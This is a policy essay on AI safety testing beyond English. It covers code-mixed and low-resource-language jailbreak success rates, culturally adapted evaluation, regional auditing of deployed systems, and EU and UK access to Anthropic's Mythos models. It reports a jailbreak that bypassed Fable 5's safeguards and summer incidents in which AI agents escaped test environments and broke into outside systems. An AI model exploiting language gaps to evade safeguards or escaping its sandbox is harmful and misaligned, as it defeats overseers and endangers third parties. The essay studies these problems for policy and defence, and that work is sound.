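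OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly safer in the low-resource languages, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 also showed no disadvantage. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe in the low-resource languages, even though the study's summary puts all frontier models from the three big American developers within one point. The gap was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for the small Korean model EXAONE 3.5 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta.

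This is good evidence that developers can fix the problem, at least for direct requests in a single language, but weaker evidence that they have fixed it in everyday use. MultiJail has been public for years, so developers may have trained their models on it or on very similar prompts. The three low-resource languages each have tens of millions of speakers, and the result may not carry over to smaller languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between the languages that safety research covers and those that deployed models serve.

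Many people also mix languages within a sentence, which researchers call code-mixing. Hundreds of millions of people who speak both Hindi and English type this way by default, according to *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026). On matched questions, all three models in that study were substantially more likely to make up facts in Hindi or mixed Hindi and English than in English. The survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) also finds that safety behaviour gets worse in mixed text.

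Banerjee and colleagues report the largest effect in a review of their own 2025 experiments. Harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% of the time in code-mixed versions, which combine languages. The rate passed 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The researchers trace the failure to the model's attention, the mechanism that weights some words more than others. In code-mixed text, the model gave less weight to words such as "violence" and more to harmless ones.

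In *Going PLACES* (2026), local participants in the Global South wrote prompts to provoke unsafe images. ShieldGemma, a Google safety filter, flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in English, and it missed at least a fifth of those in their code-mixed form. The effect looks far smaller as a share of all prompts (2.13%) because the filter called over 90% of them safe in either form. The English versions were machine-translated, which may account for some of the difference.

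The gap has thus narrowed for the best models in single languages, but most of the evidence on code-mixed language comes from other models and filters. Someone would have to test the current leading models on code-mixed language to learn whether the gap has narrowed there too.

### When translation changes the test

Some failures have more to do with culture than with language. Banerjee and colleagues built a test covering 11 cultures and 11 subjects, such as religion, migration and corruption. Small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard measures of toxic language still gave answers that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful. One question in the Network's exercise concerned denying girls an education. The English answer strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer disagreed only mildly and said girls could benefit from school. Both answers were acceptable under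 the grading rules.

Polite phrasing complicates grading too. Farsi responses often gave an explanation before refusing, and the automated judge missed refusals that didn't come first. It even missed a Kiswahili refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't...").

A translated prompt may also no longer test what its author intended. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became an innocent-sounding request to "copy" it. Another prompt was meant to elicit the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* in breach of copyright, but the Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired. The Canadian team translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so a tester in Hong Kong might have marked some of them differently. Vij and colleagues conclude that testers should adapt prompts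 to each culture, not just translate them literally.

### A remedy from India, and a ready-made filter

Banerjee and Mukherjee, both at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, worked with Hazra on a remedy that suits researchers with little computing power. For each language, they identify the few attention heads (small components of a model) that contribute most to harmful answers and adjust only those. Changing about 3% of the model's parameters improved safety in all ten languages they tested and preserved its general abilities. A separate correction for mixed-language text restored about 80% of the safety that mixing had removed. Both results come from the methods' developers. The first method also requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed models.

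They also found that factual corrections made to a model in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. The experiments used research techniques for editing a model, which may differ from how companies update their products. Still, the results give local testers a reason to check again after a developer announces a fix.

A filter that screens requests before they reach the model needs no access to the model's weights. The Canadian team tried Granite Guardian, a small ready-made filter, on the agent tasks, and it flagged 99% of the Telugu fraud prompts and 96.5% of the Telugu leakage prompts. These rates seem to favour a general tool over a regional one, unless the filter also flags many harmless requests, which the team does not report. If the 96.5% covers all the leakage tasks, the filter must have flagged nearly all the harmless ones too, and a bank or clinic could hardly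 use it. Local testers could help by measuring the false alarms, even if they built nothing themselves.

### A weakness in one language is open to everyone

People can translate a request into almost any language for free, so a criminal in London can exploit a weakness in Zulu without speaking it. Suppose sᵢ is the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses in language i. Against somebody who can try all n languages, the model's protection P is at most

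P ≤ min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

In this weakest-link pattern, a model's overall safety can be even lower than its safety in its worst language, because different requests may succeed in different languages. If a model mistakenly answers a given request with probability 0.05 in each of ten languages, and the errors are independent, someone who tries all ten succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. If the errors always occur together, the probability stays at 0.05.

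A test in a language with few speakers can therefore protect people who don't speak it. Because some of the benefit goes to other countries, the speakers' own governments will tend to spend too little on such tests, so richer countries have a selfish reason to help pay for them.

However, this argument applies to deliberate misuse, not to bad advice in a local language, which mostly harms the people who speak it. An attacker also gains little unless the model is competent in the language, and the half-finished Farsi tasks suggest that it often was not. The danger is probably greatest in languages that a model handles well but in which its safeguards are weaker.

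The widest gaps on MultiJail were in models with public weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, so a skilled criminal does not need to use a language in which the safeguards are weak. Language gaps add more to worldwide misuse through closed models, where the measured gap was small, and by unskilled users of online services that run open models. So for direct requests in a single language, worldwide misuse is now a weaker reason for local testing than it was in 2023. Protecting local users is still a strong reason, particularly where businesses and public services choose small open models because they are cheap.

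### Local speakers or local institutions

Critics can accept all this and still object that it calls for speakers of the languages rather than regional infrastructure. Those speakers could add questions to a shared test or work for a developer. The Network's own exercises are good evidence for this objection. Canada's institute graded Farsi and Telugu in both exercises, and Cantonese in the first, without an office in Iran, India or Hong Kong, and Singapore's institute graded Hindi. For the exercise on agents, Australia drew on CSIRO's Data61, part of its national science agency, and on four other outside research groups. The participants in *Going PLACES* found weaknesses in image safeguards through organised challenges.

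The Safaricom task is probably the best example. A Kenyan team wrote it, Singapore's institute ran it, and Canadian graders found that it exposed a weakness in an Indian language. No regional organisation in Africa or South Asia took part. A shared test suite with many local contributors can find such weaknesses more cheaply than a separate laboratory in every region.

But the participants in the same exercises chose languages in which their own institutes had fluent staff. Hindi and Telugu were included because people in Singapore and Canada knew them, while Hausa, Amharic, Thai, Bengali, Arabic and Spanish were absent. Immigration and hiring in rich countries are a poor way to decide which languages get tested. Kenya, by contrast, took part through its own institute, so it could add Kiswahili and write its own fraud tasks.

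A standing institution can also repeat the tests. If agents become more dangerous in Farsi as they improve, somebody has to test each new model, and volunteers may no longer be available. A developer's own Farsi speakers can do this and have better access than outsiders, but the developer decides what they test and whether anyone else sees the results. A university or an independent research group could avoid that problem if it had steady funding. The arguments for an institution are continuity and the power to choose the tests, and neither requires a government laboratory.

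Testing AI models in a particular language does not always require a regional body. Telugu speakers live mainly in two Indian states, so a national team could serve most of them. French is an official language in 27 countries on several continents, and France's institute already tests models in it, though its graders may miss problems specific to Senegal or Haiti. The case for regional testing is stronger for Kiswahili, because Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda share it as an official language and could split the cost of graders. Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore could do the same for Malay.

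The evidence therefore most strongly supports using local experts, since automated judges and literal translations repeatedly failed without them. The evidence for lasting local institutions is good but less direct, and these could be as small as a few paid graders at a university with a say in the shared tests. The evidence supports a regional body mainly where neighbouring countries share a language and none would pay for the work alone.

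## Do regions face harms that existing safety institutes do not examine?

A chatbot that fails in Telugu is still the kind of system that safety institutes test, but many people encounter AI in other forms, such as a credit score, a program that decides who gets welfare, a police camera or a cloned voice asking for money. Some advocates of regional infrastructure argue that the institutes' mandates leave most of these out, because the institutes exist to study the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

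If that is right, better translation cannot solve the problem. A program that uses a country's school and court records to predict which children are in danger is not a frontier model, so testing frontier models in more languages does not examine it. But the argument from mandate does not by itself justify a regional safety institute, because courts and regulators already deal with banks, police forces and ministries.

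### The African agenda

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, sort Africa's risks into the three groups of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the field:

- Malicious use. Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear that governments will use facial recognition against their opponents. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to pose as relatives and ask for mobile money.
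- Malfunction. Models trained mainly on European and American data may fail African patients or borrowers, and power cuts can interrupt a diagnostic tool. During the war in Tigray, Meta's moderation systems missed hate speech.
- Systemic risks, which come from AI's wider effects on society. Chatbots threaten call-centre jobs in Kenya and Ghana, data centres need scarce water, and discarded hardware ends up in African dumps.

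This risk map shows where African societies are vulnerable better than it shows how much harm AI has done. Some examples involve little or no AI, such as Nigeria's request for access to delete posts on Twitter. Kenya's figure of 840 million for the last quarter of 2024 covers all kinds of cyber threats, not just those involving AI. The risks may still be serious, but the map does little to help an institution decide which to tackle first.

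Segun and colleagues also report that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries. Its researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and initiatives by non-state actors, and a country needed only one of these to count. Of the 41 African states, 11 had at least one, and only Kenya had all three.

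The standard was easy to meet, since a country could qualify without any action by its government. Part of Kenya's evidence is a plan that calls for a future strategy on safe AI. Data collection ended in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so the index does not include the policy framework that South Africa published in 2024. Finding no evidence in 30 countries also does not prove that nothing happened there. The index's publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, employs several of the paper's authors. The figure is fair evidence that few African states had taken up AI safety by 2023, but it does not measure harm.

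The paper makes five proposals:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm.
2. Found an African AI Safety Institute.
3. Teach the public about AI, through schools, online courses and media campaigns.
4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks for at least 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years, to report on incidents and bargain collectively with technology companies.

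The proposed institute would test locally developed models, study the region's risks, help regulators manage risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. But Segun and colleagues don't explicitly task it with auditing foreign-built police cameras or banks' credit scores, though such systems are prominent in their account of the risks. An African institute could therefore leave these systems unexamined, much as existing institutes do, unless its founders include those audits in its mandate.

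The early-warning system would scan social media, messaging and radio for dangerous content and alert journalists, communities and the authorities. Segun and colleagues themselves warn that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition, and such a leader could use the system to find critics. That is a reason not to let any single government control it, and perhaps a reason to have a regional operator run it, provided that member governments cannot search its data.

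### Southeast Asia's division of labour

*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) draws on six roundtables with more than 30 panellists, covering every country in the region. The panellists' worries differed by country. In Indonesia, they feared that opaque systems would set gig workers impossible targets. In the Philippines, the main concern was outsourced office jobs, and in Vietnam it was data protection and cybersecurity. In Myanmar and Timor-Leste, which have little capacity to govern AI, the main concerns were immediate problems such as misinformation, deepfakes and cybercrime.

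Of these harms, organised online crime is the clearest case for regional action. A gang can work from one country, deceive people in a second and collect the money in a third, and AI lets its members write fluently in languages they do not speak. The victims' own police cannot raid an office abroad. This is close to a weakest-link problem, in which the country with the weakest enforcement determines how well all the others are protected.

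Chua and colleagues nevertheless propose that national governments concentrate on near-term social harms and that ASEAN address frontier and catastrophic risks. They reason that most governments in the region have no staff to spare for unlikely disasters, so a single regional taskforce could track these risks for all of them. It would run planning exercises, monitor progress in AI agents, pool experts for international standards bodies and help members agree on a position. Its mandate would lapse after a review unless members renewed it, so that it would not become a permanent bureaucracy.

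This division is practical because labour inspectors and welfare ministries are national. It also matches views at the roundtables, where close to 70% of those surveyed wanted governments to focus on social risks over existential ones, although people who attend AI policy events may not represent the public. Cross-border crime does not fit the division well, since it is a near-term harm that no state can handle alone. ASEAN also decides by consensus. Chua and colleagues suggest letting willing members go ahead without the others, but a gang could then move to a country that stays out.

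### What an audit of a deployed system can find

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the argument from mandate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work with the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audits in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

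One of Eticas's audits illustrates what model testing misses. A Latin American government used a system to score 3.9 million children each month and send local offices the names of those most at risk. The developers had tried five measures of risk and kept the one the model could predict best, which was entry into a programme that separates children from their families. The system therefore found children who resembled past cases, and a child the state had never noticed could be in great danger and still get a low score.

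The developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94, which means that 94% of the time the system ranked a child who was later separated above one who was not. But separation was rare, at about 3 children in 1,000, or 300 in 100,000. If the system flagged the 5,000 of those 100,000 children with the highest scores (the top 5%), then at its detection rate of 73% it would catch about 219 of the 300 and miss 81. About 4,780 of the flagged children, or 96%, would never be separated. The list could still help a caseworker decide whom to visit first, but treating an unflagged child as safe would be a mistake.

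The auditors also found that the system scored 16- and 17-year-olds although its developers had left them out of the training data. Indigenous children got higher scores even though the model had no information on who was indigenous. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

Because the country is anonymous and the report is secret, outsiders cannot check these findings. Eticas also sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithm auditors, so both have an interest in more auditing. But they published their full audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39 in one hospital's records, 68% of the system's alarms for men were correct, compared with 39% for women. The system also missed a disproportionate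 share of the younger women in danger. Hospitals need to know this and could not learn it from any test of a general-purpose model.

### Checking the claims about the Network

Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the Network has eleven members, that its institutes have an average budget of $10 million, and that their mandates cover only frontier models and don't include monitoring after release. Several of these details are wrong or overstated.

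The Network has ten members, the same ten that Segun and colleagues list. The figure of eleven may come from the earlier Seoul statement of intent, which had eleven signatories. The $10 million budget figure fits the US centre, but the UK institute spends about $80 million a year. If all ten members averaged $10 million, the eight besides the US and UK would have only $10 million between them. Chua and colleagues report that Singapore's institute alone was allocated $37 million, although this probably covers several years.

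Galdon Clavell and Magaard also treat the International AI Safety Report as the Network's first report and criticise its focus on frontier models, but their own reference list gives a British government department as the publisher. The Network's own output includes guidance for evaluators and joint tests, which covered privacy and fraud as well as hacking. The signatories in Seoul also promised to monitor specific harms and incidents together, so their stated plan included monitoring after release.

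Their central claim still holds after these corrections. Every model in the joint exercises was a general-purpose language model, and none of the exercises examined a credit score, a welfare system or a police camera in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that richer countries have other forms of scrutiny besides their safety institutes. The UK government, for example, counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024. A safety institute's narrow mandate can therefore be harmless in the UK but leave a large gap in a poorer country such as Zambia.

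### How much "AI safety" should cover

Critics can accept that the gap is real but object to calling it a "safety" gap. If "safety" covers bioweapons, biased loans, unemployment and electronic waste, the word no longer helps anyone set priorities. These problems also require different expertise. An engineer who can test whether a model will hack a power grid has no special knowledge of labour markets, and an institute responsible for all of these problems would probably handle most of them badly. Some evidence for this worry comes from ASEAN, where Chua and colleagues find that members often fold AI safety into wider digital programmes, where it gets too little attention.

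The broad definitions also have gaps and inconsistencies. Chua and colleagues define AI safety as designing, governing and using AI in ways that prevent unintended harm. Read strictly, this excludes deliberate harm, such as fraud using a cloned voice. Segun and colleagues define the field by the risks of frontier models but include facial recognition and credit scoring, which do not require frontier models.

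Yet a narrow definition of AI safety also reflects a choice of priorities. Chua and colleagues point out that the term is not neutral. Governments and donors have funded AI safety, and whoever defines it influences which harms receive that funding. A ministry in a poor country may be able to get help to study rogue AI but not to check its own benefits system.

The dispute matters less if governments sort harms by the work needed to address them. Testing what a model can do, auditing a system in use and retraining call-centre workers are separate jobs, and a region can need all three without giving them all to one institute. Segun and colleagues' risk map is useful as a list of public problems, but it would be a poor guide to what a single institute should do.

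### Poor regions and extreme risks

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* rejects the view that extreme risks are a concern only for rich countries, an impression the argument from mandate can leave. Cecil Abungu and four co-authors wrote the December 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Segun and colleagues, who include Abungu, cite it when they argue that AI's risks may be more severe in Africa because of existing vulnerabilities and scarce resources, even though fewer people there use AI.

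The reasoning is sound for attacks that cross borders easily. Someone abroad can use an AI model to attack a country's hospitals even if that country has no AI industry and few AI users. The country's losses depend largely on how well it can defend itself and recover. In June 2024, a cyberattack hit 282 Indonesian government agencies, and Chua and colleagues report that the agencies had recovered only 2% of the data a year later. More capable attackers would do the most damage where defences are this weak.

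Exposure alone is a poor reason for a region to build its own laboratory for testing frontier models. Finding a dangerous capability is close to a best-shot good, meaning that the result depends mainly on the strongest effort, so a weak laboratory adds little to a strong one. Preparing for the consequences requires local capacity, because an institute in London cannot restore an Indonesian database or isolate a hospital network in Accra. African countries already have computer incident response teams. A region could make sure that these teams receive warnings from the strong institutes, understand them and rehearse their response.

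Regions also have an interest in decisions about extreme risks that others now make for them, such as which capabilities are too dangerous to release. The taskforce that Chua and colleagues propose could represent ASEAN's members jointly on these questions without testing any models. A region that studied only social harms would have little to contribute when governments negotiated over extreme risks.

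### Regulators that already exist

Existing regulators are already responsible for many of the harms that safety institutes do not examine. A financial regulator can demand a bank's records, order the bank to change a credit model and withdraw its licence, while most safety institutes have none of these powers. Indonesia's financial regulator has issued guidance on AI. Segun and colleagues report that 36 of Africa's 54 countries have data-protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, and they suggest building on these laws.

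A case from Argentina is good evidence that existing law can work. Civil-society groups challenged the facial recognition system that Buenos Aires used to look for fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that court-ordered technical examinations found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and that the court declared the system unconstitutional. When Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, it had the expertise but was denied access and, unlike the court, had no power to compel disclosure.

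However, laws do little without enforcement, and Segun and colleagues say that many African states enforce data protection laws weakly. Weak enforcement can undermine new duties too. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of their hiring software, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. Regulators may also lack the skills to evaluate a model, so an official with the right to see the child-welfare model might still accept the 0.94 at face value.

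To address these weaknesses, several small countries could share a team of auditors while each national regulator kept the authority to obtain data and order changes. Development banks could also commission audits, as the Inter-American Development Bank, a regional institution, did for Robot Laura without a safety institute or a new law. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation and publication a condition of funding, although funders can impose such conditions only on systems they pay for.

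### Which harms need a regional body

A national regulator should mainly handle a harm when the victims, the evidence and the organisation that can fix it are all in one country. Regional work makes sense when the harm crosses borders, when one state is too small to bargain with a foreign company, or when the state itself is causing the harm. The table applies these tests to the main cases.

| Harm | Who should act first | What a region can add |
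| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair credit scores | National financial or data-protection regulator | Shared auditors and methods |
| Faulty welfare or hospital systems | National ministry or health regulator | Audit conditions on development loans |
| Organised online fraud | National police and bank regulators, acting together | Shared reports, joint investigations and common minimum rules |
| Failures of foreign platforms in local languages | National communications regulator | Collective bargaining and language experts |
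| Abusive state surveillance | National courts | Review by a regional human-rights court |
| Lost jobs | Labour ministry | Little that requires a safety body |
| Dangerous frontier capabilities | The strongest evaluators, wherever they are | Warnings, exercises and a common position |

Fraud is the best argument for a permanent regional operation, because investigators need to connect reports from several countries quickly. Governments that disagree about speech or elections can also often cooperate on fraud. A safety institute could help by testing which models assist fraudsters, but police and banks would do most of the work.

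Surveillance is the hardest case. A data-protection office that answers to the president is unlikely to stop the president from using surveillance cameras, so oversight from outside the country would be most valuable for this harm. But regional organisations consist of governments, some of which use the same cameras, and a court's judgment has little effect if the state ignores it. An independent university group could at least publish its findings, if its researchers were safe from arrest.

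## What happens when a region depends on others for access to models?

Leaving tests of dangerous capabilities to the strongest evaluators saves money, but it makes every other government dependent on them. Advocates of regional infrastructure argue that a government unable to test a closed model (one that stays on its developer's servers) has to trust either the developer's account of it or the findings of a foreign government's institute. The developer wants to sell the model, and the foreign government can keep its findings secret, study only the dangers to its own country, or stop the developer from sharing the model.

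The US centre has stopped publishing, which illustrates the worry about relying on another country's findings. Congress started asking why in August 2026, according to the Associated Press. Two former officials also said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. In either case, foreign governments that relied on its published reports no longer get them.

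The argument runs together two kinds of dependence, though. A region with its own institute no longer needs others to run tests and interpret the results, but the institute still needs permission to use a closed model. How much permission it needs depends on the kind of access:

| Access | What an evaluator can do | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published weights | Run, retrain and test the model freely | Nobody, once the evaluator has a copy |
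| Public online service | Test the model with the developer's safeguards on | The developer or its government |
| Special access, sometimes before release | Test the model with some or all safeguards off | The developer or its government |

Pre-release access allows an outside evaluator to test a model before its developer releases it. It matters most for dangerous capabilities, because finding them before release gives the developer time to change its plans and defenders time to prepare. In 2026, governments fought over pre-release access to Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic.

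### The Claude Mythos case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model could find security flaws in software better than most people can. The company did not release it to the public, but gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

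The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos that month and published its assessment. It found a significant improvement over earlier models but could not say whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's agency confirmed it was in talks, and it had not been able to test the model.

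By mid-May, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the company's most advanced cyber model. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, adds that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the EU its own cyber model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber. The offer covered businesses, governments and the AI Office, and included briefings from OpenAI's engineers.

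On 31 May, Anthropic offered to give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model. Around 10 June, an ENISA spokesperson said the two sides still had to agree on terms, according to Pulcini in *Cybersicurezza*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* had wrongly treated access as settled the day after the offer.

That same week, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those inside the US and Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company then disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort customers by nationality.

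Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order's wording also covered British testers, although Anthropic says the UK institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

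Washington later eased the restrictions, and on 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. But ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) also reports, from one unnamed source, that the UK institute had no access to the new version. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

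Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) repeated the Telegraph's report without confirmation from the White House or the two companies.

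The UK kept access to at least one developer throughout. Its institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September release, and on 1 December published results for that model and GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute planned to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

### Reasons for keeping a model back

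Anthropic had a plausible security reason for limiting the release in April. A tool that finds flaws can help attackers as easily as defenders, and a head start lets defenders repair widely used software first. People outside the programme also benefit, because a repair to Microsoft's software protects its customers in Lisbon as well as in Seattle. Techzine reports that Glasswing's members could share their findings with regulators, which gave European agencies a way to learn about flaws without using the model.

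These benefits have gaps, because a European bank may run old software that it built for itself, which no American company will search for flaws. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official whom Schaefer interviewed, thought that European banks were among the most exposed, while top American banks already had access. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reports a calmer view from Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board. He told members of the European Parliament that companies were already repairing flaws successfully with less sophisticated models. Neither article gives an example of a European breach that access to Mythos would have prevented, so the harm from exclusion in those months is uncertain.

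Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might have wanted only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. The concern about leaks is reasonable for a small group but weakens as the group grows. Suppose each organisation with access has an independent 0.1% chance of letting a criminal use the model. With the 52 or so organisations that had access in April, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵² ≈ 5%. By June the programme had about 200 members, as NDTV Profit's *Explained* reports, and the chance would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%. Adding one more agency would then raise it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Keeping ENISA out for fear of leaks made little sense by then, unless it was a much riskier user than the average member.

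The US government's reasons are harder to judge because it gave few. Anthropic says the June letter did not explain the security concern. As the company understood it, officials had learned of a jailbreak that let Fable 5 find software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in saying so, but its claim is specific enough for outside experts to check.

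Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US government. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. LBC says the dispute was easing by June, and nothing shows that it caused the order. Still, a foreign region that depends on an American company can lose access because of a dispute it has no part in.

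The September request had a clearer purpose. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before it shared new models with partners. Any government would want that, and asking allies to wait is milder than excluding them, but the wait can use up most of the time available for testing. If a developer allows four weeks for outside tests and the US review takes three, a British team has one week left. The delay would probably be longer if the small and leaderless US centre did the review.

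### What the EU can demand under the AI Act

In May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that once the AI Office could enforce the AI Act in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed to. The enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

| Power under the AI Act | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
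| Information (Article 91) | The Commission can require documents and answers from a developer | First requests on 24 August; more to OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office can test a model, with access through an interface or to its source code, if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk | None reported |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it | None reported |
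| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None reported |

The threat of a fine supports the other powers, because a developer can be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to developers of general-purpose models three weeks after its powers began. It asked extra questions of developers whose models carry systemic risk, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who saw the process first-hand because his firm represents developers, says the Office has moved from a very cooperative approach to expecting companies to have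 their documents ready. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The October requests concerned security failures over the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), in which the small site Bot Mutiny relays a Euronews report. If that is right, the legal power mattered, because a government without it would have had to accept what the companies chose to disclose.

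A European Commission spokesperson said in December that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Some outlets prematurely called this an investigation, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

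The Act's main weakness for this purpose is that it largely exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the EU market, though not tests under real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could contest either interpretation in court.

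The exemption leaves the EU weakest before release, when access matters most. The Act lets the AI Office evaluate models on the market, but it creates no general right to test unreleased models, and a developer can avoid the duty by not selling in Europe. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, gave this as the reason the EU had no power over Mythos in April. But The Decoder notes that under EU guidelines, a model used only internally still counts as being on the market if it is essential to a service sold in the EU or affects people's rights there. If Anthropic sells Fable 5 in the EU, the Commission could also argue that its powers over Fable 5 extend to Mythos 5, since the two are the same underlying model.

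Events so far give little support to Regnier's prediction. Five weeks after the powers took effect, the EU had access to Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1. Its access to Mythos 5 followed an offer Anthropic had made two months before the powers took effect. The powers may have sped up the negotiations, but the dates do not show that they did.

### Why the UK had access before the EU

The UK and the EU differed in at least four ways that could explain their access.

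| Possible cause | UK | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical reputation | More than 100 technical staff; at least 16 models tested by April 2026 | More than 125 staff in the AI Office, but serious hiring problems in 2025 and no comparable record |
| Legal power over developers | None | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Market size | About 70 million people | About 450 million people |
| Relations with Washington | Closer, but strained by the September request | Tense; Trump accuses the EU of using its laws to target American firms |

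Legal power was not necessary for access. The UK had none when it tested Mythos in April, and OpenAI made its offer to the EU three months before the AI Office could enforce anything. A large market did not guarantee early access either, since the EU is a larger market than the UK but waited until September. Market size may still have helped the EU indirectly. LaCasse describes OpenAI's offer as a competitor's attempt to position itself as an alternative, and a company has more reason to court a large market than a small one.

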